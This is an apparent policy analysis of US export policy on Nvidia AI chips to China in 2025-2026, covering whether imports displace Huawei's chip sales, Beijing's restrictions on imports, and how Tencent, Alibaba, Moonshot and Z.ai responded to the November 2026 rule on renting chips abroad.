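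Deliveries to the mainland were small even for the biggest buyers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. With imports this low, K + M is about 1.2 million H100e at most. The H200s would have displaced Chinese chips only if demand had been below that, and all the evidence on demand suggests it was much higher.

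When Trump announced the sales, Phillips-Robins expected few exports. He cited an IFP forecast that, without restrictions, China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year, cutting America's lead in installed computing power from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. Beijing's limits and Washington's licensing prevented purchases on that scale, so the events of 2026 don't show how mass imports would affect Huawei.

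He also pointed out that some H200s would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented. A licensed module of eight H200s cost roughly 1.5 million yuan, about 15% less than on the grey market, so buyers who already relied on smugglers had a good reason to switch. Because these purchases replace other Nvidia chips, they add little to China's computing power and take no sales from Huawei.

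### Signs of a shortage

Prices are some of the best evidence that demand exceeded supply. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. IFP had put the price of such a server at $400,000 to $500,000 in May 2025. Buyers would not have had to pay so much if Chinese chips had been a good and plentiful substitute.

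But a high price for H200s proves only that H200s were scarce. Weak Chinese chips could have been sitting unused at the same time, as some of the computing capacity in subsidised data centres apparently was. The evidence that good Chinese chips were also scarce comes from buyers. Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia Chips* that officials planned in July to let large AI companies buy some H200s to offset a shortage caused by soaring demand. In December, after some H200s had arrived, people at or close to the platform companies still said that domestic production could not keep up.

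A much larger order for weaker Nvidia cards is more likely to reduce Huawei's sales. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. If the cards are below the 4,800 TPP at which the 2023 US rule controls every chip, each provides at most 0.3 H100e and the whole order at most 0.9 million H100e, about as much as Huawei's output for 2026. The cards would also compete with Chinese chips for inference, the work those chips do best. It is unclear how many cards Nvidia will deliver, but counting only H200s would leave out any Chinese chips they displace.

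### Where the model breaks down

Chinese and American chips suit different work, but the model treats every H100e as interchangeable. One H100e of arithmetic costs $27,000 with an H200 and about $40,000 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT. Each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth costs about $5,600 with the H200 and $5,000 with the 950DT. A company would therefore choose the H200 for training but might choose the 950DT for serving a few users at a time, even if it could buy unlimited numbers of either.

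Imported H200s can displace Chinese chips even if companies use them only for training runs that no Chinese chip could do. A company that trains on new H200s can move its old H800s to inference, where they may take the place of Ascends. But imports can also raise demand for Chinese chips, because better models attract more users, and companies serve some of those users with Chinese chips.

The Chinese government can also reserve part of the market. Let G be the number of chips wanted by buyers who may use only Chinese ones, such as state data centres. If G is at least as large as K, these buyers take everything that Chinese factories make, and imports displace nothing. China's planned network of state data centres would cost about $60 billion a year and use at least 80% domestic chips. If half of the money went on chips, at least $24 billion a year would go on Chinese ones, enough for 1.2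 million at $20,000 each. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, so this programme alone could absorb most of its output.

IFP expected Beijing to protect demand in this way, citing China's 2023 ban on using memory chips from the American company Micron in critical infrastructure. It also predicted that officials might restrict Nvidia's sales until Huawei had sold all the chips it could make, and then loosen the restrictions. In the model, the government would keep M at or below D − K.

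Under China's import policy of July 2026, companies had to state how many H200s they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The permitted purchases were for training, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Another proposal would have required companies to buy a certain ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase. At a ratio of one Chinese chip for every two H200s, importing 2 million H200s would have guaranteed sales of 1 million Chinese chips.

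### How imports could slow Huawei without costing it a sale

Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes this year, imports could reduce how many it makes later by shrinking its revenue, its user base or the demand it expects.

A shortage lets Huawei charge more, so imports could reduce its revenue even if it still sells every chip. Suppose it sells 1.5 million chips a year and imports push its average price down from $20,000 to $18,000. It would lose $3 billion a year in revenue. If it would have spent a quarter of that on new production, its investment would fall by $750 million a year. The Chinese government could make up the difference fairly easily, given how much it already spends on the chip industry. More money would also do little to raise output if export controls keep a factory from buying the machines it needs.

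Imports could also leave Huawei with fewer users to find faults in CANN, though the shortage of Ascend chips already limits their number.

Expected demand may affect memory production more than production at Huawei's own factories. If CXMT expected imports of American chips to shrink Huawei's orders in 2028, it might convert fewer production lines from ordinary memory to HBM in 2027, even though Huawei was sold out at the time. State orders or a long-term contract with Huawei would remove much of CXMT's risk in converting the lines.

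In an invented example of the trade-off over time, Chinese supply starts at 1.1 million H100e in 2026 and grows by 60% a year without imports. With imports of 1 million H100e a year from 2027, it grows by only 50% a year.

| | Without imports | With imports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese output in 2030 | 7.2 million | 5.6 million |
| Chinese output from 2027 to 2030 | 16.3 million | 13.4 million |
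| Imports from 2027 to 2030 | None | 4.0 million |
| Total computing power added | 16.3 million | 17.4 million |

With the imports, China has slightly more computing power by 2030, but its chipmakers are producing nearly a quarter less. Supporters of the sales could cite the lower output, and opponents could cite the higher total. The result depends on how much imports slow the growth of Chinese supply, which nobody has measured. If growth fell by only five percentage points, Chinese companies would lose about 1.5 million H100e of domestic chips over the four years but gain 4 million from imports.

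### Chinese chipmakers' sales with and without imports

Huawei grew quickly while China was importing large numbers of Nvidia chips. Futurum reported an almost 14-fold rise in Huawei's quarterly AI-chip revenue. During that period, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which would have cost $15 billion to $20 billion at the $10,000 to $13,000 a card that IFP reported.

Huawei grew despite those imports, though it might have grown faster without them. But even with another $10 billion in orders, Huawei would not have made many more Ascend chips unless it could also get more TSMC dies and foreign memory.

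IDC reported that Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% in the first half of 2026, which amounts to about 530,000 chips. If Huawei shipped half of its 2025 output, or 400,000 chips, in the first half of that year, its shipments rose by about 170,000, a third of Nvidia's decline. Nvidia's 34% market share implies that suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei shipped about 740,000 chips, so smaller Chinese companies may have filled much of the rest of the gap.

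Chinese chipmakers sold more when Nvidia sold less, as they would if imports displaced Chinese chips. But Chinese output was rising anyway as factories expanded, and in a shortage buyers would have taken the extra chips even if Nvidia's shipments had held steady. Reports of queues and insufficient production in 2026 suggest there was such a shortage, at least of Huawei's best chips. Small chipmakers with weaker products may well have lost some sales to imports.

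Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* argued that the H200 "does not replace Chinese production; it adds to it". That is true of the small number of H200s that arrived, but it wouldn't necessarily be true of the 2 million that Chinese companies ordered, or of imports of any size once Chinese factories catch up with demand.

### Whether US restrictions created Huawei's market

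Nvidia argues that the bans gave Chinese chipmakers customers. In December 2025 it told Reuters that blocking all American exports had "only benefited foreign competition". Events in late 2026 partly support that view.

After the November rule, Tencent considered moving about $2.2 billion from Nvidia to domestic suppliers. That equals about 12% of Huawei's yearly AI chip revenue, at the late-2025 rate of $4.7 billion a quarter. If Tencent lost access to Nvidia's chips altogether, most of the budget would go to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne. Orders this large give chipmakers better prices and more confidence to expand, whether or not they can deliver the chips in 2027.

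Some of the money that would have bought Nvidia chips will not go to Chinese chipmakers. AsiaOne's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. These companies would have less reason to cut back if Chinese chips were available to replace the lost Nvidia chips. The expected cutbacks are therefore evidence that Nvidia's chips were mostly adding to China's supply of AI chips, not displacing Chinese ones.

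"Restrictions" also covers two policies with opposite effects on Huawei. A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while controls on chipmaking machines, foreign foundries and HBM reduce what it can make for them. The November 2026 rule included some of each. IFP prefers limiting Huawei's supply to competing for its customers. It proposed barring all sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which print the circuits on AI processors and the most advanced memory, because most Chinese buyers could still legally buy some older models.

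### The B30A

IFP made its case in October 2025, when the United States was reportedly considering sales of Nvidia's B30A to China, which it never approved. The B30A was to have one processor die and four stacks of memory, half as many of each as the B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time. It would have provided about 1.9 H100e, roughly twice as much as an H200, at a reported price of $22,500. Chinese companies could have built training clusters as powerful as American ones by linking more chips together, for about 20% more money.

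IFP estimated how much more computing power American companies would acquire than Chinese ones in 2026 under different policies. It made each calculation twice, once assuming Nvidia and its suppliers could make extra chips for China (elastic supply) and once assuming they could not (inelastic supply).

| Policy and sales in 2026 | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
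| No sales and no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| No sales, but 4% of US chips smuggled | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Other US chipmakers sell to China too | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

These results assume that imports displace no Chinese chips, because IFP used the same figure for Chinese output throughout. This assumption has little effect on the American lead. In the scenario where China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output, it imports about 7.4 million H100e and makes 0.63 million, for a total of about 8.0 million. American companies acquire 19.6 million with elastic supply, so their lead is 19.6 ÷ 8.0, or 2.4. If the imports had displaced every Chinese chip, the lead would have been 19.6 ÷ 7.4, or 2.6.

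IFP probably underestimated Chinese output, since Epoch AI now expects 880,000 H100e from Huawei alone. But China would still have imported several times as much computing power as it could make. Even if the B30A had taken all of Huawei's customers, the lost Huawei output would have offset only a small part of China's gain in computing power that year. The case for selling the B30A would have had to rest on weakening Huawei in later years.

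### The cost to other buyers

If Nvidia can't expand production, each chip it makes for China reduces what it can supply to other customers. In IFP's 45% scenario with inelastic supply, American companies would get about 5.5 million fewer H100 equivalents than they would without the sales, a 28% cut. Buyers in other countries would lose another 1.8 million.

Other buyers could lose more computing power than China gains, because an older chip uses scarce parts less efficiently. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and provides one H100e, while a B200 has 192 gigabytes and provides 2.3. If memory limits production, the memory in one new H200 could have provided about 1.7 H100e in B200s (141 ÷ 192 × 2.3). Other buyers would then lose about 1.7 H100e for each one that China gained.

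Supply was tight in 2026. Stan reported that Huang said in August that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher" than Nvidia's forecast. The company had also warned of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*. Nvidia can expand supply over time by ordering parts in advance, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Supply is therefore more flexible over a few years than over a few months.

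The H200s that Nvidia sold to China probably did little to reduce the supply for other buyers. Nvidia started with 700,000 chips in stock, including about 100,000 that combined the Hopper processor with a general-purpose one, so it didn't need to make more to fill the small orders that went through. Licensed sales to China were 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October. But to fill all the orders, Nvidia would have needed at least 1.3 million more chips. It had already asked TSMC to start making additional H200s, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2026.

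Nvidia promised that selling H200s to China would not affect its ability to supply US customers, and the January 2026 rule made that a condition of a licence. Neither the promise nor the rule protected buyers in Europe, Japan or India, who might have had to wait longer for chips.

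## What Chinese firms did when US supply was cut or restored

Since 2022, Washington has repeatedly changed what Chinese companies may buy. Each change is a rough natural experiment, because analysts can compare what the companies did before and after an outside event altered their supply. It is rough because every large Chinese company faced the same change at once, and without a similar group that kept its old supply, it is hard to know what the companies would have done anyway.

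### Stockpiling before October 2023

The October 2022 controls hardly interrupted sales, because Nvidia soon offered the A800. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about $1 billion for some 100,000 A800s due that year and the rest for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rule then barred both the A800 and the H800. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies acquired 237,000 of the two models, equivalent to about 155,000 H100s.

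These stocks hid much of the effect of the ban. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2023 that the company had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after Washington barred the chip. A company can evidently keep releasing good models for more than a year after losing a supplier, so its releases in that period are weak evidence of whether it still needs the supplier.

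Chinese firms also switched to Chinese chips, but not much. Reuters reported that Baidu ordered 1,600 Ascend 910Bs from Huawei in August 2023, a tiny order compared with the Nvidia orders. Lau said Tencent would move inference to weaker chips, keep its best ones for training and look for Chinese alternatives. After Nvidia released the H20 in early 2024, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million. Huawei could not have supplied chips on that scale, so the return to Nvidia is evidence of a shortage but only weak evidence of lock-in.

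### The H20 ban of April 2025 and its reversal

In early 2025, Chinese companies again bought ahead of a possible ban. The Information reported that they ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. Some of that was probably ordinary demand, because DeepSeek's R1 had just set off a rush to offer AI services. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April and said the ban had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion.

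Tencent's capital spending fell to 13 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier, and its president, Martin Lau, blamed the supply of AI chips. Tencent had not shifted all the money it would have spent on US chips to Chinese ones. Lau said the company had enough chips for its own use, so the shortage mostly limited what it could rent to customers. By the June quarter of 2026, its spending had risen to 52.8 billion yuan. The shortage had delayed Tencent's expansion by a few quarters, but much of the later spending went on US chips again.

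After Washington let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Chinese firms bought few of the chips. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to 26 October. On the fourth test, that looks like bridging. But Beijing was discouraging the purchases, and Nvidia blamed both geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, so nobody can tell how many H20s the firms would have bought without Beijing's pressure.

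A few months later, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, so they clearly still wanted Nvidia chips. The H200 is far better than the H20 for training, where Chinese chips were weakest. The difference in demand is therefore consistent with companies returning to US chips only for work that Chinese chips do badly. The order for more than 3 million RTX Pro cards in October 2026 fits this explanation less well, because those cards suit inference. Companies may have wanted them because they couldn't get enough Chinese chips, or because they still preferred Nvidia for inference.

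### Moving training abroad

The biggest lasting response to the cuts was to rent Nvidia chips abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in Southeast Asia. It also reported that the servers there used H20 chips, which is surprising because data centres outside China could legally buy much stronger ones.

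The H20 ban probably sped up this move but did not start it. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Chinese internet companies built data centres in the region over the two years before December 2026, so some of the building may have begun before April 2025. The rentals continued after H20 sales resumed. Companies had reason to rent abroad whether or not they could import the H20, because US rules never allowed Nvidia to sell its most advanced Blackwell chips in China.

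The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero estimated that by late 2026 about a third of the working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had Chinese owners or tenants, with an upper bound of 63%. She noted in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that there is no public data on tenants. Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, according to a report by The Information cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

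When Chinese companies lost access to one Nvidia chip, they used other Nvidia chips elsewhere. Their progress in 2025 and most of 2026 is poor evidence that they could do without US chips, because they never had to. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that Chinese vendors were "still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models".

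### The weeks before the rule of November 2026

The November 2026 rule on remote access was the first to threaten chip rentals, and the companies expected it. Stanciuc had reported in August that the US government was studying them after the release of Kimi K3. On 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe, which was still legal.

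Six days later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the scandal around Jensen Huang had set off a wider rush. A major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to secure chips abroad, and smaller developers were considering the same. They feared that the scandal would help a bill on remote access pass the Senate. The House had passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January.

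Nvidia had meanwhile begun to tighten supply on its own, so the cut has no clear starting date. It reportedly told data-centre customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Demand for rented chips was also unusually high just before the rule, so comparing early November with December will overstate how much the rule reduced normal use.

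Rental prices give an early hint of what happened next. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, said in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) that data centres in Asia were trying to sell American customers the capacity they had meant for Chinese ones. But the price had already been falling in October and was still far above its level of $4.55 a year earlier. Jain also has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company is building an exchange for computing capacity.

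If American customers sign long contracts for those chips, Chinese companies may not be able to rent them again soon, even if Washington relaxes the rule.

### What companies said and planned after the rule

Most of what is known comes from the companies' earnings calls on 18 and 19 November and two Reuters reports on 26 November and 2 December.

| Company | Plan before the rule | Change after it | Source of the claim |
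| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | Spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 | May move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers | Unnamed people |
| Tencent | New version of Hunyuan about every two months | Next version may take longer | Its president |
| Alibaba | More than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 | May lower the target | Its chief executive |
| ByteDance | Not reported | Moving part of its Nvidia budget to Chinese chips | Unnamed people |
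| Moonshot | Six months between major models | Twelve months or more if it loses all computing power abroad | Unnamed people |
| Z.ai | Release GLM-5.5 in November | First quarter of 2027 or later | One unnamed person |

According to AsiaOne, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had not made a final decision on how much of their budgets to move because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips and related hardware abroad, but AsiaOne gives no figure for Alibaba's plan.

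### Tencent

On the call, Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would affect training. In *小微日活3000万*, the columnist 卫夕指北 (2026) used Tencent's release schedule to show what a delay would mean. Tencent released a preview of its Hy3 model in late April, the full version in July, a preview of Hy4 in late August and the full Hy4 on 4 November. At that pace, investors had expected Hy5 around the new year.

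James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company could, however, run inference very effectively on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips, and Tencent expected no immediate effect on its cloud revenue. This is some of the best evidence of lasting change. In 2023 Lau had only proposed moving inference to weaker chips, and three years later Tencent was running much of it on Chinese ones. It made this shift while US rules still allowed it to buy H20s and, with a licence, H200s. Beijing's pressure and a shortage of Nvidia chips may each explain part of the change, but Tencent was satisfied with the results.

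Mitchell also said Tencent was pulling out of some computing contracts it had already paid for. The sums may be large, since Tencent made about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion) in prepayments in the September quarter. Its free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been positive 16.9 billion without them. The prepayments were nearly three times the Nvidia budget that Reuters reported for all of 2027. Tencent has not said how much of the money was for chips abroad.

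The December report said that Tencent's overall spending would fall in 2027. Because of these prepayments, some of that fall would have happened without the rule. Mitchell told investors that spending in the second and third quarters had been unusually high and that Tencent had now signed the long-term contracts it wanted.

Lau expected the American embargo to slow AI down but the Chinese supply chain to catch up, according to Caixin's summary of his view in *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). He spoke after a quarter in which Tencent's adjusted profit fell 6%, so he had some reason both to blame Washington for slower progress and to reassure investors.

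### Alibaba

In September 2026, Alibaba announced a target of 20 gigawatts of global data-center capacity by 2032 (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*). Two months later, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the target might have to come down because governments' policies on computing power had changed so much. He said capital spending might also fall somewhat, but Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing and its supply chain (TMTPost, *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*).

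Wu expected Alibaba's cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the next financial year, compared with 53% in the September quarter. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 53%, the slowdown would leave revenue 5% to 15% lower after a year. It is unclear how much of the slowdown is due to the rule. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026), an article on an investment site, presents the range as a slowdown caused by a lack of chips, while Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* describes it as a target that Alibaba had kept.

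On the same call, Wu said Chinese computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected. The company was already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and he expected them to be fully capable of very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027, when Alibaba also plans to start mass production of its Zhenwu V900. He said the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips would probably come from T-Head after 2027, and that cloud growth would return to more than 50% in the second half of 2028.

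Wu's dates imply that the cut will hurt for a little under two years. They are company plans for a chip that was not yet in mass production, and chipmakers often miss such dates. Alibaba also plans to give its own models and a few close partners priority for T-Head's best chips, so it could stop using Nvidia's chips while smaller Chinese developers still need them.

Alibaba's capital spending did fall in the September quarter, but that quarter ended almost seven weeks before the rule.

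### Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot's warning is the clearest sign of heavy reliance. The first of the two Reuters reports, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), says Moonshot expected the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027, according to KIberblick.

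If a new model takes a fixed amount of computing, halving the available computing power doubles the development time. By this rough calculation, Moonshot's warning suggests that chips abroad provide at least half of the computing power it uses to develop models, unless the extra months include time for moving its software to other chips. The warning describes the worst case, however, because BIS may still license some of the rentals.

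Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence than it looks. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion weights, in November. One of Reuters' sources said it was late partly because American developers had got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is very unlikely to have caused the delay. It may, however, push the release past the new end-of-year target and into 2027.

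Z.ai also kept releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. A company short of computing power has more reason to look for such designs. If Z.ai's claim holds up, the harm was smaller than its loss of computing power would suggest.

### Why the same facts support two readings

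Supporters of chip sales can argue that if losing access to Nvidia chips doubles Moonshot's development time and slows Tencent's next model, then Chinese companies did rely on US technology in November 2026, and Washington could hurt them by withdrawing it. Opponents can point out that within about two weeks of the rule, China's three largest buyers were moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Huawei, T-Head and other Chinese suppliers, as one would expect if they were leaving Nvidia.

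Both are right about the facts, but neither the delays nor the redirected money can show whether the dependence would have lasted. Suppose two companies each rent 100,000 H100e abroad. One intends to use Nvidia chips for as long as it can, and the other plans to switch to Chinese chips in 2028. If both lose the rented chips, both will fall behind schedule and order Chinese chips, because nothing else is for sale. We can only tell which chips companies want by seeing what they choose when both kinds are available.

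Tencent's plans come closest to such a choice. Its sources said it might move up to half of its Nvidia budget elsewhere now, and most of it if access ended. Tencent would apparently keep spending at least half on Nvidia chips while it could, which suggests it still saw no good Chinese substitute for part of its work. It was also willing to move a large part before it had to, but the risk of another ban is enough to explain that, even if Tencent thought Nvidia's chips were better value.

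The redirected money will also buy a different kind of computing power. Half of Tencent's budget, about $2.2 billion, would buy 110,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs at the price Epoch AI assumed, and they would do as much arithmetic as 55,000 H100s. The same sum would buy about 81,000 H200s at $27,000 each. With the Huawei chips, Tencent would have a third less arithmetic for training but about 13% more memory bandwidth for inference.

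### What would separate the two readings

The first question is whether Chinese companies replace the computing power they lose when US supply is cut. A better measure of this than company announcements is the extra computing power that Chinese chipmakers supply because of the cut, divided by the computing power that all Chinese companies lost. If Tencent outbids DeepSeek for a batch of Huawei Ascend chips, it can announce that it has made up its loss, but DeepSeek falls further behind and China's total stays the same.

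If Chinese companies lost all the computing power they were renting abroad, replacing it would probably take years. They were renting roughly 1 million H100e, and Huawei's whole output for 2026 is about 880,000, most of which already has buyers. Garcia Herrero added that AI chip designers have to compete with makers of phone and car chips for SMIC's capacity. A slow recovery would prolong the harm, but it would be evidence of scarce factories and memory rather than of lock-in. If companies had plenty of Chinese chips and still could not train their models on them by 2028, that would be much better evidence that they depended on Nvidia's software.

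Some early evidence should come by about March 2027. Hy5 will be clearly late if it has not been released by then, and Alibaba should know by then whether its own chips can handle its largest training runs. Garcia Herrero suggested watching rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, US licences for Chinese tenants and cancelled leases. These would show how much capacity Chinese companies had lost, but we would also need to know which chips trained their next models to tell whether they had replaced it.

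The best evidence would come if US supply reopened, through resumed sales or many BIS licences for rented chips. That might happen as part of a deal with China, since the two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. The fourth test would then depend on whether Tencent kept its inference and Alibaba kept its Qwen training on Chinese chips, not on how many Nvidia chips they ordered.

Even that test would work only if the companies were free to choose, and in 2025 they were not. Better sources would also help. Anonymous people close to Tencent or Moonshot may want Washington to believe that its rule helps Huawei, or Beijing to believe that the companies are loyal customers of Chinese chipmakers, and readers cannot judge their motives without knowing who they are. The companies' 2027 accounts will show how much they spent, but the companies rarely disclose whose chips they bought.

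## Whether the Chinese government will let the dependence last

Chinese companies can legally import only the AI chips that their government lets in, so the fourth test, how buyers respond to a cut in supply, applies to the government too. Once Washington allowed the sales, a government locked in to US chips would let them back in for every kind of work, while one using them only as a bridge would admit them just for work that Chinese chips could not yet do.

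### Beijing's measures since 2024

The Chinese government was subsidising its chip industry before it limited chip imports. Its main fund for the industry, known as the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in May 2024, when Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's H20. That timing fits the argument in Just Security that access to US chips would do little to weaken China's own programme.

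Beijing turned against the H20 in the summer of 2025, soon after Washington let sales resume. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, questioned Nvidia about security risks, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that Howard Lutnick's remark that the US wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology had insulted senior officials and hardened their position, which would have made dependence less likely.

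In September 2025 the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China. IFP wrote a month later that China had banned purchases of both chips.

The Chinese government then required new data centre projects that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Goreja (2025) noted in *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions* that Beijing had long been reluctant to use foreign technology in critical infrastructure. But the rule reached beyond critical infrastructure, because most Chinese data centres had received some state funding.

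Local governments also made Chinese chips cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same output. A company that uses 40% more electricity at half the price pays 30% less for electricity than it would with the H20 (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7), though electricity is only part of the cost of computing.

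By June 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was drafting a plan for a 2-trillion-yuan network of data centres. The network would link scattered sites into a single grid by 2028, mostly under China Mobile and China Telecom, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The plan requires at least 80% local technology, which is looser than the complete ban of November 2025, so officials may have accepted that Chinese suppliers could not yet provide everything.

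| Date | Measure | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 344 billion yuan for the Big Fund's third phase | Public company registration |
| August 2025 | Pressure on companies to avoid the H20 | Unpublished guidance |
| September 2025 | Halt to tests and orders of the RTX Pro 6000D | Unpublished order |
| November 2025 | Only Chinese AI chips in new state-funded data centres | Unpublished guidance |
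| November 2025 | Cheaper electricity for users of Chinese chips | Local subsidies |
| January 2026 | Block on H200 imports, then conditional approvals for a few companies | Instructions to customs agents and individual approvals |
| June 2026 | At least 80% local technology in a national computing network | Draft plan |
| July 2026 | Limited H200 purchases for training | Messages to selected companies |
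| September 2026 | Signal that companies may buy the RTX Pro 5500 | Request for purchase plans |

Beijing published few of these measures, so most of what outsiders know about the import limits comes from anonymous sources. Unpublished guidance is also easy to reverse, because officials can start approving purchases without repealing anything.

### The first H200 deliveries

Almost no H200 chips entered China in the six months after Washington approved their export in January 2026. Chinese customs officials told agents that month that the chip could not enter. China's first import approvals, in late January, came with conditions that put buyers off. In May, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that Nvidia had still earned nothing from the H200 in China and that she was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed", The Straits Times reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs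 BIS, told Congress on 14 July that only a "trivial" quantity had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before 19 August. The NDRC had to approve every purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Washington had reportedly cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 reported in May, so each had received about a tenth of its allowance. To support Chinese chipmakers, Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the rest outside the mainland. Regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, Deccan Chronicle reported.

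In principle, this arrangement served both of Beijing's aims, because a company could train its models on H200s in Hong Kong or farther away while its mainland data centres still needed Chinese chips. But Hong Kong did not have enough electricity. ByteDance and Tencent would each have needed up to about 115 megawatts to run 90,000 H200s in standard eight-chip servers.

While Beijing was pushing American chips offshore, the US rule of November 2026 also restricted what Chinese companies could use there. A Malaysian data centre serving ByteDance with 90,000 H200s, for example, would be at almost 120 times the threshold for requiring a licence.

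AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November, but that Beijing still had not approved large-volume imports. Small quantities also came in through intermediaries. Sellers in mainland China were offering servers with Blackwell chips under US export controls for more than 20 million yuan each. Beijing's limits therefore restricted licensed imports but did not close the grey market.

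### What the limits cost China

Beijing gave up a lot of computing power. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that a House committee released records of US approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, all marked as not shipped. If each was about as powerful as an H200, they would have added almost 50% to the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China at the end of 2025. The fewer than 200,000 chips that Beijing was considering in July would add at most 11%. They would have about a fifth of the computing power of a data centre with 400,000 Blackwells, a size The Straits Times gave for the largest sites.

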